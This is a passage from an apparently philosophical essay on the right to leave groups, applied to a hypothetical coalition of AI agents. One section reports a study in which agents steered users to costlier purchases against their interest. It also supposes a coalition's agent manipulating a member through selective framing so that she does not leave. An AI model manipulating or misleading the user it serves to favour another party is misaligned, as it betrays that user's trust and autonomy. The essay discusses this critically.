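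Okin would agree that Ines lacks a realistic right to leave while the ban is in force. She would also ask who counts as a member. Suppose the coalition gives each household one account, and Ines's neighbour Marta shares an account in her husband's name. Marta keeps the books for a dozen members, but her earnings, credits and client ratings go on the household's record. Her husband may withdraw at a month's notice, but Marta has no such right because she was never a member. If the marriage ends, she will have no record of her work to show a new client.

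The coalition's rules don't mention sex, so someone who read only the rules would find no discrimination. Okin criticised liberals for overlooking this kind of inequality inside the home. She would want every adult to have her own account, record and agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same starting amount of virtual currency so that agents bargain on equal terms, though they admit that more capable agents might still bid better. On Okin's view, Marta would have to count as a user and receive the same amount.

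Shachar would ask why Ines must give up everything to escape one rule. Suppose Ines objects only to joint bargaining, because she wants to charge less and choose her own clients. Selective exit would let her set her own fees while keeping her insurance and her place at the coalition's events. If enough members did this, the managers would have reason to bargain in a way members liked better.

Selective exit would work less well for the insurance. Suppose 100 members share a fund and split its costs equally. Twenty are in poor health and cost it $6,000 a year each, while the other eighty cost $1,000 each, so everybody pays $2,000. If forty healthy members leave the insurance but keep their other benefits, the remaining sixty must pay about $2,670 each, and more healthy members will want to leave. The coalition could fairly require members to stay insured for a few years at a time, or make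 them wait before they rejoin.

Ines may need proof of the work she has done for the coalition's clients, which selective exit cannot provide, just as it cannot provide the *get* that an Orthodox wife needs. A court could order the coalition to supply the proof. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital certificates that a marketplace signs and a seller keeps, so she might already have it when she leaves. She would still have to find clients who trusted the coalition's signature.

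### Where the analogy is weaker

Ines joined at 35 by signing a contract, whereas the commune member never chose to enter her group from outside. Ines's staying is therefore better evidence that she accepts the rules, but it is good evidence only for the rules she agreed to when she joined. If the managers introduced the two-year ban last year, she has accepted it only by not leaving, and leaving was already difficult by then.

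The coalition also cannot claim a right to be left alone on grounds of conscience. Kukathas bases his case for toleration on people's need to live by their beliefs, and few people need a group insurance rate to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that a group's right to exclude people depends on what the group is for. Churches can appeal to freedom of religion and speech, while a business mostly wants to exclude people who would not be profitable. Some libertarians reject this distinction and would let a business choose its members as freely as a church.

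Unless the libertarians are right, a state has far more room to act here than it had with the Hutterites or the Jehovah's Witnesses. It could cancel the two-year ban and make the coalition hand over Ines's claims record without judging anyone's religion. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the law treat a coordinated system of agents as a single accountable body, much like a company. Without such a rule, Ines might have to show which of 40,000 agents had shut her out.

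A religious community could run a coalition too. Its agents might refuse to trade on the Sabbath or to deal with apostates, and its members might regard both rules as part of their faith. The arguments about shunning would apply again, and shunning would be much easier for the elders to enforce, because the agents would handle everyone's messages and calendars. A mother who now secretly has lunch with her expelled son might no longer be able to hide it.

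#### Would leaving cost anything at all?

Krier doubts that people will be stuck with their agents. He expects competition to bring the cost of switching close to zero, and thinks users will quickly identify and abandon agents that exploit them. He also thinks that network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, are far weaker for AI models than for social media.

This may be true of the companies that supply agents, but most of Ines's losses don't depend on her supplier. She could replace her agent in an afternoon and remain a member, but if she left the coalition, she would lose three-quarters of her income even if she kept the same agent. Her clients and friends belong to the coalition, so it has strong network effects even if the software does not.

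Krier's digital union also needs its members to stay together. Suppose his 10,000 residents demand $5 million from the factory, or $500 each, and the factory needs the consent of more than half of them. It could offer 5,001 residents $600 each to leave the union and consent. That would cost it about $3 million, and the other 4,999 would get nothing. If the residents expect this, each may accept much less than $500 for fear of being left out.

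So a coalition may have a good reason to make leaving somewhat harder. Trade unions face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one of their answers, the closed shop, in which anyone who takes a job must join the union. Some philosophers defend this as a way to secure workers' basic rights. A coalition that mainly bargains is probably more like a union than a church, and it could fairly ask members not to leave during a negotiation. This doesn't justify a two-year ban on all business with Ines, which would punish her long after any negotiation had ended.

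### Where the analogy is stronger

#### When there is nowhere outside

Ines can hope to live outside the coalition because most people do not belong to it. Suppose it grows until nine in ten households are members. She still earns $60,000 a year, but only $3,000 now comes from non-members. Joint bargaining brings in $9,000, members who prefer to hire members pay her $42,000, and members who would hire her anyway if the rules let them pay her $6,000. If she left and the state removed every external cost, she would keep only the $3,000 and the $6,000. She would also pay $2,000 more for insurance, leaving her $7,000 a year to live on.

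Barry's remedies would then fail Ines, because most of her loss would be associative. No client would wrong her by preferring a member, whose work the coalition guarantees, but together the clients' choices would leave her without a living. In 1992 Kukathas avoided this problem, that of an archipelago without a mainland, by requiring a wider society that leavers could enter. By that standard, even he should say that Ines lacked a substantive freedom to leave.

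Whether a coalition could become so large is disputed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI systems mediate more of culture and social life, people who don't use them will be at a growing disadvantage. In some parts of culture, people might eventually be unable to opt out of using AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. This argument is about AI in general, so applying it to a single coalition is an inference. Tomašev and colleagues mention a more direct route, in which the law forbids dealings with unregistered agents. If people could register only through the coalition, anyone who left it would be shut out of the market.

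*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could well be wrong, since economic or political breakdown might also slow AI development. Competition authorities might break up a dominant coalition long before it included nine households in ten.

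Having several rival coalitions to choose from would help Ines only if one of them admitted her. As in Kukathas's archipelago, each would have the right to refuse a designer with a bad back and a record of leaving, so they could all turn her away.

Krier suggests that governments or charities could pay for a basic agent for people who cannot afford one, much as public defenders represent poor defendants. His concern is inequality, but the agent would also give people who leave a coalition the kind of entrance path Ben-Porath wants for people who leave sects. A public agent might not be enough if nearly everyone belonged to one coalition, because it could find Ines work only if members were willing to hire her. The state might also have to make the coalition guarantee her work on the same terms as a member's, for a fee. Members most need rights inside a group when they can hardly leave it,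 so the coalition would owe them much of what a government owes its citizens, including a vote on its rules.

#### When the coalition's agents describe the alternatives

Ines might ask her agent whether she would be better off outside the coalition, but *Et Tu, Brute?* gives some reason to doubt its answer. The researchers had agents read a user's inbox or profile and rank choices from a fixed pool of 200 options. In one example, an agent found three emails about finance, inferred that the user would pay more for a seat, and recommended a $601 business-class ticket although a $91 ticket was available. Agents sometimes failed their users in this way even when the researchers told them to act in the user's best interest.

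That study was about shopping and does not show that agents would hide the case for leaving a coalition. But advice about leaving would be much harder to check than the price of a flight, because nobody knows exactly what Ines would earn on her own. Her agent could discourage her without saying anything false, by starting with the lowest estimate and reminding her of the emails in which she worried about her daughter's school fees.

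Somebody might also gain from this. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve along with its user's. A coalition could also be a shadow principal. If it takes 5 per cent of the $45,000 a year that it brings Ines, it will lose $2,250 a year when she leaves.

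Krier would answer that the market will expose agents like this. Rivals and researchers can test them, as in the flight example. But a traveller who never sees the $91 ticket has no reason to complain. Similarly, a member has no reason to look for another adviser if she never hears what she could earn outside the group.

If Ines stayed only because her agent had convinced her that she would be ruined outside, her staying would be non-voluntary on Olsaretti's account, like the choice of the bank manager who gave in to a robber with an empty gun. Galston's knowledge condition would also fail, even though Ines has internet access at home. The coalition could fix this fairly cheaply by sending each member a yearly statement of what she would keep and lose if she left, and by paying for an hour with an adviser who earns nothing from her decision.

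#### When children grow up inside

Ines has some protection against bad advice because she remembers what she earned before she joined. Her daughter was four when Ines joined. By eighteen, the girl may have spent most of her life with an agent that chose her tutors, arranged her holiday jobs and introduced her to many of her friends, nearly all of them members' children. She never signed a contract, so the best reason for treating the coalition differently from a church does not apply to her.

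No one has yet grown up in such a coalition, so we can only guess how it would affect the daughter. She would probably be far better educated than the commune member and would certainly know that other people live differently. But she might never have found a client, agreed a price or settled a quarrel without her agent. If Raz is right that people learn a way of life mostly by habit, she would probably find it harder to start doing these things without one at 30 than her mother would at 41. She would also have no record of her own if the coalition had put everything she did on her mother's account.

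Galston's conditions would justify teaching children at school to find a supplier, negotiate a price and compare insurance policies without help from the coalition's agents. Okin would add that girls must learn these skills as well as boys. Parents in the coalition would have much less reason to object than the Amish had in *Yoder*, since the lessons would not contradict their beliefs.
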